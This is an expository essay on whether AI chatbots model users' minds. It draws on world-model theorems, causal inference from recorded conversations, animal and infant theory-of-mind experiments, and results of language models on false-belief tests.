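Another argument starts from action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps. The agent sees the full state of its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and every state is reachable from every other. On each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

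√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets for each of a series of values of k. One bet wins if an action produces the result at most k times in many attempts, and the other wins if it does so more often. A competent agent switches from one bet to the other when k is near the true average, so the switching point gives an estimate of P. In a simulation with 20 states, the researchers recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

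A chatbot's action might be telling a joke, and the result might be a laugh. A system that could reliably steer users through long sequences of reactions would have to contain good estimates of how likely those reactions are. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly even if no one can infer these probabilities from its choices. A chatbot trained to get a good rating for each single reply is rather like that agent.

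A chatbot also cannot see the full state of a user. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extension assumes that the agent's goals concern the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not model the hidden states at all. Calming a user down is a goal about a hidden state, but developers train chatbots on ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which the system observes.

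Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses them, for example to plan. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it only shows, under strong assumptions, that the regulator must respond to the same state in the same way each time. A regulator could do this by responding identically to every state, so a chatbot that flatters everyone would count as a model of its users by that standard.

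### Recordings can mislead about reactions

A chatbot's reply helps cause the user's reaction. A network that has only learned what followed other people's replies can get the effect of its own replies backwards, even if it predicts the recorded conversations perfectly.

In a hypothetical set of recordings of 100 people, half are upset. Someone soothes 90% of the upset people and 10% of the calm ones. Upset people cry 40% of the time if soothed and 60% if not. Calm people never cry.

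| | Soothed | Not soothed |
|---|---|---|
| Upset | 45 people, 18 cry | 5 people, 3 cry |
| Calm | 5 people, none cry | 45 people, none cry |
| Everyone | 18 of 50 cry (36%) | 3 of 50 cry (6%) |

In the recordings, people cry 36% of the time after someone soothes them, six times as often as when nobody does, because people mostly soothe those who are already upset. Soothing actually reduces crying, since 20 of the 100 people would cry if someone soothed them all, compared with 30 if nobody soothed any of them. The 36% figure correctly predicts what happens in the recordings, but a chatbot that used it to choose its replies would avoid comforting anyone.

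The two calculations differ only in how they weight the upset people:

p(cries | soothed) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

p(cries if we soothe everyone) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20.

A system that represents how the person felt before the reply avoids the error. If it represents someone as upset, it predicts a 40% chance of crying with soothing and 60% without, so it correctly chooses soothing. Knowing the person's earlier state also improves predictions of the recordings, so pre-training favours representing that state.

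However, the text has to show the earlier state. If the person soothing saw a trembling lip that the transcript leaves out, the network can't tell upset people from calm ones. It may also treat its own soothing words as evidence that the other person is upset. In the recordings, soothing raises the probability that the other person is upset from 50% to 90%, but that inference depends on the person soothing having seen the lip, and the network produces its words without that information.

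Post-training partly avoids this problem. When developers compare two answers to the same message, the sender's state is the same for both, so it can't explain why one answer did better. But such comparisons usually record which answer a rater preferred or a program scored higher, and the sender might have reacted differently. Studies of live use have begun to measure how well chatbots forecast reactions.

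### Learning about causes by watching

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits recorded data cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that recordings can contain other people's experiments. For example, a network trained on a scientific paper receives experimental data without doing the experiment itself.

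Researchers trained a network to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert altered each variable in turn, observed what happened, and then chose the change that would raise a target variable most. In the training data, variable D never affected variable E. In the test it did, and the network could now make changes itself. It found the new link and scored close to the best possible result. Watching the expert was enough to teach the network how to discover causal links, but it had to make changes itself to use that method.

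Explanations also help. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the reward alone was not enough to identify which feature mattered. When networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, they later chose objects by shape. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model that had only been pre-trained. The model could learn from four worked examples how to experiment, and then apply the method to a kind of feature that had never been the right one in those examples. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

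Text about people often reports what someone did and what happened next, and often explains why. For example, someone writes on a forum that an apology made things worse, and another person explains that it came across as an excuse. A network could learn from this that the reason for an apology affects how people take it, which a bare record of apologies and arguments might never reveal. But the experiments used small systems without feedback loops, while in a conversation each side keeps changing the other. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn by acting to be more reliable than those that only watch.

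A chatbot can run a small experiment by asking a question. Suppose that 90% of experts and 20% of novices at the help desk can name their graphics card. A correct answer lowers the probability that the user is a novice from 50% to 18%, whereas a question that everybody can answer leaves it unchanged. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests training language models on interviews in which each question is the most informative one to ask next. After enough answers, the system would have an estimate of the person's personality that it could use to predict all further answers on the subject. The proposal says special training is needed because a model that is simply told to ask questions might imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst, roughly as ELIZA did.

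## Experiments on animals and infants: reading behaviour or reading minds

Arguments about training can't establish whether a particular system attributes mental states to people or only reads their behaviour. Psychologists faced this question long before chatbots existed, because animals and babies can't explain their predictions either.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and seems to have believed in the horse's abilities. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so deliberate signalling seemed unlikely.

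The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, had people ask questions without knowing the answers, for example by holding up a number card they hadn't looked at. The horse Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when the questioner didn't. He also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

Pfungst then watched the questioners closely. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number they straightened up a little without noticing. Hans began tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened. Pfungst could start and stop him with these movements without asking anything.

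Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he was very good at reading behaviour. To earn his reward, he only had to stop tapping when the questioner's posture changed. He didn't need to know that the questioner expected a particular number. Pfungst discovered this by separating the cue from the right answer, and later researchers have tried to do the same with less obvious cues.

### The logical problem

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a man with a problem, such as being locked in a cage, then let her choose between photographs. She usually picked the one that showed a solution, such as a key. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she understood what the man was trying to do. But she might have picked the key because she had seen keys together with locks.

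Later experiments had a similar problem. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes (2014) describes one from 1990 in which a trainer called the Knower watched someone hide food in one of four cups while another trainer, the Guesser, was out of the room. Each trainer then pointed at a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower's advice, perhaps because they understood who had seen the food, or perhaps because they had learned to trust whoever had stayed in the room. So the researchers kept both trainers in the room and put a bag over the Guesser's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees again preferred the Knower. But they chose at chance in the first five, which suggests that they learned during the test to avoid whoever had worn the bag.

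*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) used competition for food, which is closer to chimpanzees' everyday lives and needs no training. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched a person hide food, and a dominant rival could sometimes watch too. The low-ranking animal was more likely to go for the food when the rival had not seen where it was, and also when a different dominant animal, which had not watched, took the rival's place.

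Daniel Povinelli, who had led the 1990 experiment, was not convinced. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form general ideas about behaviour. A chimpanzee that has seen many rivals purse their lips and bristle can recognise a threat display and expect a charge. In the same way, it could learn that a rival who was present and facing the food will probably go after it. This rule predicts everything Hare and colleagues found, including the effect of swapping the rival, without any reference to seeing or knowing.

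Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls cannot solve this problem. Nobody can observe a mind directly, so an animal that attributes knowledge to a rival must infer it from something visible, such as where the rival was facing. Another animal could use the same visible fact to predict the rival's behaviour without attributing any knowledge to it. Any success can therefore also be explained by rules about behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

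The philosopher Elliott Sober set out the two explanations as causal chains, which Andrews (2016) discusses in *Snipping or Editing?*. With a dominant chimpanzee D and a subordinate S, they are:

- *Behaviour reading:* D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's behaviour
- *Mind reading:* D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's mind → S's behaviour

Both chains start and end with the same observable events. Sober suggested looking for the extra step by combining two tasks. When chimpanzees steal food from a person, they prefer to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. An animal that thinks about whether the person will notice has one reason for both choices, so if it makes one, it should be more likely to make the other. An animal with separate rules about tunnels and trapdoors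 should show no such connection once the researchers have allowed for what it sees and hears.

Andrews replies that a behaviour reader could connect the two tasks too. It might have learned that it loses food whenever a rival *detects* the food, where detecting means only responding to something, as litmus paper responds to acid. Its choices in the two tasks would then be linked, just as a mind reader's would. But if a behaviour reader can use concepts this general, it is hard to say what it lacks that a mind reader has. Andrews concludes that in some cases knowing such regularities is the same as knowing about mental states.

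### The goggles test

*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) proposed a test in which the subject has never seen how others behave in the relevant situation. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair, say the red one, but not the other. The colours are swapped for half of the animals. The chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear either pair.

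Separately, the animal learns to take advice from a trainer who was present when someone hid food. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room, one in red goggles and the other in blue. The researchers don't consistently reward either choice, so the animal can't learn the answer during the test. If it prefers the advice of the trainer in red, it must have used what it learned from wearing the goggles itself.

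Povinelli and Vonk recommended a version with buckets in place of goggles, which they argued would avoid their objection to earlier tests. The bucket's colour is arbitrary, so the animal could not know what it means through evolution or everyday life, and it has no experience of how others act with a red or a blue bucket over their heads.

### What infants and apes did

Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, combined this idea with a false-belief test. One group of infants played with an opaque blindfold, and the other with a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through. The infants never saw themselves or anyone else wearing one.

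Both groups then watched an actor put on the kind of blindfold they had tried. While she wore it, a puppet took away an object that she had seen in a box. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, which adapts the procedure to test a computer model, explains that the infants had learned from earlier scenes that a light and a chime came just before the actor reached for the object. Their eye movements at that moment therefore showed where they thought she would reach. Senju and colleagues found that infants who had tried the opaque blindfold expected her to act on a false belief about where the object was, while those who had tried the trick blindfold did not.

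The scene looked the same to both groups, so a rule about its visible features can't explain why they reacted differently. The infants must have drawn on their own experience of the blindfold.

The results for apes depended on the task. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) gave 25 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary eight minutes with a mask shaped like a hand mirror. On one day they could see through it up close, and on another day it was opaque. An experimenter then held the mask in front of her face and turned towards one of two cameras with a toy hanging below it. The researchers expected the chimpanzees to follow her gaze less often if they had found the mask opaque, but the chimpanzees looked at the correct camera in about 60% of trials whether the mask had been see-through or opaque.

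The chimpanzees may still have understood the mask. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a turned head automatically, since a quick glance takes little effort and might reveal a snake.

In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees tried to steal food from an experimenter, who took it away if she saw them reaching. They could choose between a box with an opaque lid and a box with a screen for a lid. The experimenter could always see through the screen, but the chimpanzees could see through it only when it was open. With both lids closed, the boxes looked equally safe, and the chimpanzees could know only from earlier experience that the experimenter would see a hand in one of them. This time they used that experience successfully. A test without a competitor checked whether they simply liked opaque boxes.

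Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a test more like the one for infants. Apes first learned whether they could see through a new kind of barrier. They then watched a video in which an actor saw someone hide an object and went behind the barrier. While the actor was there, the object was moved and then taken away. Eye tracking showed that only apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the actor to search where the object was first hidden.

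Other species have had mixed results. Andrews notes that ravens have passed a version of the goggles test, but *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed one.

### Objections to the goggles test

Even success in the goggles test has another possible explanation. The philosopher Robert Lurz argues that an animal might learn from its own experience that the blue goggles are opaque, just as it learns that a stone is heavy. It could then apply a rule such as "a rival with something opaque between its eyes and the food won't go for the food", which requires an idea of opaque things but no idea of seeing.

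Andrews suggests a simpler alternative, that a chimpanzee in opaque goggles may notice only that it can't do much while wearing them and expect the same of anyone else who wears them. Penn and Povinelli answered that the animal would still have to recognise a general inability to follow what is going on, since bumping into things does not by itself explain why someone would ignore a begging gesture. Andrews thinks this inability could equally be a fact about what information the wearer has, with no reference to experience.

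Heyes replied to Lurz that an alternative explanation must be more than coherent to be taken seriously. Someone would need to show independently that animals have such a concept of opacity, or at least design an experiment that could show it. Heyes prefers alternatives based on known processes of memory and attention. In one well-known task, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a human figure in the room faced only some of the dots, which looked like evidence that they automatically worked out what the figure could see. But the effect was just as strong when researchers replaced the figure with an arrow, which can't see.

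Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, goes further in defending the animal experiments, arguing that results support a hypothesis only if the test would probably have gone against it had it been false. For example, if a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more shows 50 kilograms both before and after a runner's marathon, that is good evidence that the runner did not lose over five kilograms. But it is no evidence about a loss of half a kilogram, because the scale would have shown 50 kilograms either way.

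According to Halina, the hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others see has passed many tests, each of which could have failed to find the predicted difference. The behaviour-reading hypothesis has not passed such tests, because its defenders add a rule to explain each positive result and count every negative result as support. In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Halina adds that any science that refers to unobservable things faces the same difficulty.

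Halina is right that an explanation made to fit the results gains no support from fitting them. But by the same standard, a food competition provides little evidence against the rule that a rival who faced the food will go after it, because an animal using that rule would have behaved the same way. The goggles test is stronger because a rule about visible cues predicts no difference between the two groups, but the test cannot exclude Lurz's rule about opaque things, which does predict a difference.

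### What is an internal state about?

Lurz designed an experiment to solve the problem. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It also learns, from toys, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. If the subordinate then grabs a real banana that the dominant chimpanzee can see only through the red barrier, it seems to have understood that the banana looks fake to the dominant one.

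But Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* shows that a behaviour reader could also pass this test if it learned that yellow things behind red barriers lead to the same behaviour as orange things in plain view. Buckner thinks that a clever enough critic can find such a rule for any experiment, and that this raises the more general question of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

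People recognise cows by their looks, mooing and smell, so a disguised horse with a recording of mooing and some manure could fool them. Yet nobody concludes that their idea of a cow is really an idea of certain looks, sounds and smells. Buckner, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske, suggests that what an idea is about depends on how it changes with learning. People who discover the disguise will look for better signs of a cow. Similarly, an animal's internal state is about what a rival sees, rather than where its eyes point, if the animal keeps revising its cues to track seeing better. For instance, it might learn to use sounds or lighting, or to ignore the eyes of a rival that turns out to be blind.

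To apply this to a chatbot, suppose a user explains that when he writes "fine" he usually means that he is annoyed. A system that tracks his annoyance should from then on treat "fine" as a sign of it and combine it with other signs. A system that has merely linked certain words to apologies might respond to "fine" as it did before. A change in how the system treats "fine" would be a better sign of a user model than any single correct guess about his mood. It would not show that the system has a human concept of annoyance, but a user model doesn't require one.

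### What changes with AI systems

The two causal chains differ only in a step inside the subject. In animals, researchers mostly have to infer that step from behaviour. In a neural network, they can read the activations with probes and change them by steering, then observe what the network does. Povinelli and Vonk complained that nobody had specified what an attributed mental state contributes beyond what rules about behaviour do. Researchers can look for that contribution directly by changing a network's activations.

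Researchers can also test a network thousands of times without it learning from one attempt to the next, if they start a new conversation each time and don't change its parameters. The chimpanzees couldn't be reset in this way, and they learned about bags during their 30 trials.

The goggles test, however, doesn't transfer well to a system trained only on text, which has no sight of its own to extrapolate from. Someone can tell it that the blue goggles are opaque, and it can combine that statement with the many descriptions in its training text of how people behave when they can't see. Success would show that it can apply general knowledge to a new case, but not that it had used its own experience to understand someone else.

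Researchers could imitate the goggles experiment more closely with a multimodal model by showing it what a camera records through each pair, then asking it about a person wearing one of them. But it is unclear whether the model would treat those pictures as its own view or only as more pictures.

Access to activations doesn't remove Buckner's question either. A probe that seems to detect a user's worry may be detecting exclamation marks, so researchers still have to vary the cues, as Pfungst did.

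Good evidence that an AI system models a person should therefore meet four requirements:

1. *Success where surface cues point the other way.* Suppose a customer writes "Great, thanks so much!" after a third parcel has failed to arrive. A system that relies on the wording will expect a satisfied customer, while one that takes account of what has happened to her will expect a complaint.

2. *Keeping a person's belief apart from the facts.* The infants and apes knew that the object was gone, but they could still expect the actor to look for it. Likewise, a system may have information that the tenant's deposit is safe. It should still predict that she will hesitate to complain for as long as she believes otherwise. Written false-belief tests for AI systems focus on this ability.

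3. *An internal state that researchers can read.* They should be able to recover the tenant's belief from the activations, even in conversations that express it quite differently from those they used to train the probe.

4. *Behaviour that changes as expected when researchers change that state.* If they edit the activations to represent the tenant as believing that her deposit is safe, the system should stop reassuring her about it and should expect her to complain more readily. Its answers about what the law says should stay the same.

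## Written tests of what a character believes

Most research on whether language models can distinguish a person's belief from the facts uses very short stories. The format comes from child psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983. In one version that researchers have given to language models, John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box and goes to work. John comes home, unaware that the cat was moved. The tester then asks where the cat is, where John thinks it is, and where he will look for it.

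The cat is in the box, but John will look in the basket because he believes the cat is there. Anyone who answers every question based only on where the cat really is will say that John will look in the box, as most children under about four and a half do. Getting all three answers right seems to require keeping track of what John believes as well as where the cat is.

In the other common type of story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

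*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that a system could pass these tests simply by assuming that the character is always mistaken. Careful testers therefore add nearly identical stories in which the character knows the truth.

### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's changes

The debate about language models began in early 2023, when Kosinski tested several models on 40 such tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% and the second 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, according to the early results that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites.

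The final version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each task had eight stories: one with a false belief, three closely matched ones with true beliefs, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right, which someone guessing between two answers would manage once in 256 attempts. The model that had scored 93% solved 20% of these tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. The drop suggests that much of the early success came from stories that a model could get right just by assuming the character was mistaken.

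Ullman published *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* in 2023, between these two versions. Ullman took one story of each type and changed both in four ways, so that the character no longer had any reason to be mistaken. In one altered story the bag is transparent, and in another Sam can't read. In the most extreme, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the "chocolate" label herself. GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 87% that she believes it contains chocolate, and on the other seven changes its probability for the wrong belief was between 94% and 99%. Adding a space before one sentence was enough to change GPT-3.5's answer about which snack Sam loves.

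Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked only two of the 40 tasks. But when Natalie Shapira and colleagues made the containers transparent in a whole set of label stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time.

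### People make some of the same mistakes

Ullman assumed that people would find the changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this as part of a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, the models made practically no errors over 15 separate sessions each. Most people did as well, although 5 out of 51 made one error on the new stories.

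The researchers then gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. A wrong answer to one of these stories is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it first appeared. The models did significantly worse than people, though, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

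### What goes wrong with the transparent container

A model may fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs, such as not connecting "transparent" with being able to see inside. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by adding one missing step at a time to such stories. In one example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. There were 14 such stories, and each model answered every version 20 times.

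| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that the models lacked knowledge of the physical world, having never seen a transparent bag. But stating the physical fact made no difference, while stating that Anna recognised the contents helped. GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that someone who reads a label on a see-through container will also notice what is in it. Inferring what a person knows from what she can see is a central part of theory of mind.

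The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the ice cream almost gives away her belief. GPT-4 still had to infer from her delight that she loves ice cream, and it usually did. Pi and colleagues reasonably conclude that it was doing more than matching surface features of familiar stories, since their additions didn't make the stories more similar to the standard ones. With the same help, GPT-3.5 scored only 54%, barely better than guessing.

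### Newer models

The standard stories no longer challenge good models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four models that can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed every simple false-belief story. They also passed the stories about what one character thinks another believes, apart from one error by Grok.

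Ullman's stories had been public for years by then, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones with the same kinds of changes. The table compares the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the right belief in Ullman's stories with the four newer models' average score over two questions per story.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 (Ullman) | Four newer models (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled container is transparent | 0% | 94% |
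| Character can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has revealed the truth | 2% | 94% |
| Character packed and labelled the container | 10% | 88% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0% | 13% |
| Object sits on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% |
| Someone phones to announce the move | 0% | 100% |

Writing out the reasoning helped. On the first four changes, Claude scored 100% with it and 69% without.

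The two rows near zero should be read with some caution. In the story behind the last failure, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. The supposedly correct answer is that when Adu comes back, he will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. But the story never says that he looks around, and it does say that he doesn't know what happened. Many people might answer "the chest" too, and de Haan and colleagues didn't test any. The summary of Claude's reasoning is more revealing than its score. It describes the story as a "classic false belief task" and goes straight to the usual answer, with no mention of what Adu would see as he walked in.

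A similar habit shows up in a larger set of scores that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier research. These concern a reworded collection of false-belief and true-belief stories. OpenAI's o3-mini can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and its results changed as follows:

| Reasoning effort | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
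| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini more often judged that characters held false beliefs, whether or not they did. Anyone who looked only at its false-belief scores would have thought it had nearly mastered the task. But o1 improved on true-belief stories with more effort, though only from 37% to 49%. GPT-4o had the opposite bias to o3-mini, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

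Models also do worse when a story doesn't follow the classic plot. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program that generates random stories about people moving between rooms. For example, Bob might see Alice go into one room but miss her later move to another. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 scored 100% on the classic story, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Twelve students who each answered 50 questions about the random stories averaged 96%.

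In 2026, Getachew and Saparov gave newer models stories with 100 events and asked questions such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. They also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, a factual question with the same answer. Every model did better on the factual question. The factual question includes the event that matters, but to answer the belief question, the model has to work out which event shaped Bob's view of Charlie's view. The difference in scores is therefore a fair measure of how much harder this step makes the question. Progress on these questions has been slow, as GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 were only nine percentage points apart.

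Some of the errors had little to do with reasoning about what characters believe. DeepSeek R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story. GPT-4 frequently answered that it didn't have enough information, and when it named a wrong room, it often gave the one where the two characters had first met.

Models can also be consistently wrong about people's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated the doctor's possible motives for reporting the fraud on a six-point scale. They rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. If a user asks why a colleague has complained about her,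 a chatbot with this bias could be too trusting of the colleague's motives.

### Theory of mind and claims to have a mind

A model's statements about its own consciousness are a poor guide to its score on these tests. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after cancelling much of the effect of their safety training, which discourages claims to have a mind. Afterwards the models rated themselves as considerably more conscious and chatbots in general 2.3 points higher on a scale of mental qualities from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. The drop of 4.2 points was fairly close to significance, so a small effect remains possible, but nothing suggests that a model has to describe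 itself as having a mind to reason about other people's minds.

### Stating a belief and using it

A chatbot's users rarely ask it what they believe, so if it has a record of their beliefs, this has to show in what it predicts and writes without being asked about them. In a 2025 paper arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. SimpleToM, a 2024 test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, makes a related distinction. It uses separate questions about whether a character in a story is aware of something and what the character will do, to expose models that can infer a mental state when asked but don't use it to predict behaviour.

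Other tests have found gaps of this kind. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social situations but struggled to work out what to do about them. De Haan and colleagues collected results that include a test about people looking for things at home. Some of its questions are about what a person believes. Others are about what the person is looking for, and answering these requires combining the person's beliefs with their movements.

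| Model | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1% | 44.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5% | 24.5% |

The table shows that a nearly perfect score on beliefs is a poor predictor of how well a model will do at the next step. It doesn't prove that the models failed to use beliefs they had worked out, because goals may be harder to infer than beliefs.

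Ullman's experiment allows a more direct comparison, because it tested predictions of belief and action in the same story. In the last of the eight changes, the question is about Mark, who moved the cat to the box himself. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, but only 54% that he will look for it there and 43% that he will look in the box. Its prediction of what Mark would do was closer to the truth than its statement of what he believed. If GPT-3.5 had derived one from the other, the two should have agreed.

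A model can also infer what a character believes but not state it when asked. Strachan and colleagues tested this with stories about tactless remarks. In one, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stated that the speaker had known. When asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right.

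Llama 2 had beaten people on the original question, but the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and others that gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 both answered differently depending on the version, but Llama 2 did not. The original scores were misleading about what the models could infer, because Llama 2 had scored well by assuming that the speaker didn't know and GPT-4 had scored poorly by being too cautious.

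### What a right answer can show

The classic stories appear all over the internet, so a model may have learned the answers from its training data. New stories reduce this problem. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points lower than people on one test set written from scratch. Where developers publish their training data, researchers can check whether it contains the stories. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 stories that did not appear in a search of the training data of two OLMo models. People answer the false-belief questions about these stories correctly 83% of the time, so 83% is a more realistic standard for models than 100%.

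A new story may not stay new to a commercial model for long. Hu and colleagues warn that developers can train a model on the examples it failed, so that it passes next time without having learned anything general. They recommend using models that anyone can download, because these stay the same after a test comes out.

Even when a story is new, a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of a fork that someone moves from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model might predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Testers can control for this by swapping the two places, as Kosinski's reversed stories do. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules of this sort, but they also want tests for learned associations,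 as in research on animals.

Some rules are harder to exclude. "People look for a thing where they last saw it" gives the right answer in most of these stories without any mention of belief, which is the same logical problem as in the animal experiments. The story with the phone call tests this rule, because the character last saw the object in the old place but has heard about the new one. GPT-3.5's answer followed the rule and was wrong, while all four newer models gave the right answer. The newer models must have used something broader that covers what people hear as well as what they see. The more such a rule covers, the harder it is to tell apart from keeping track of beliefs. Written answers can't show whether a model computes something like this or relies on many narrower rules. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should try to find out which computation a model uses, not only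 whether its answers match people's.

The test may also be easier for a language model than for a child. Strachan and colleagues point out that children have to set aside their own view of where the object is. A model that only reads the story has no such view, and finds both places in the text. But a written story can mislead in ways that a puppet show doesn't. Hu and colleagues note that readers expect every detail to matter, so saying that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag may suggest that she will have to rely on the label.

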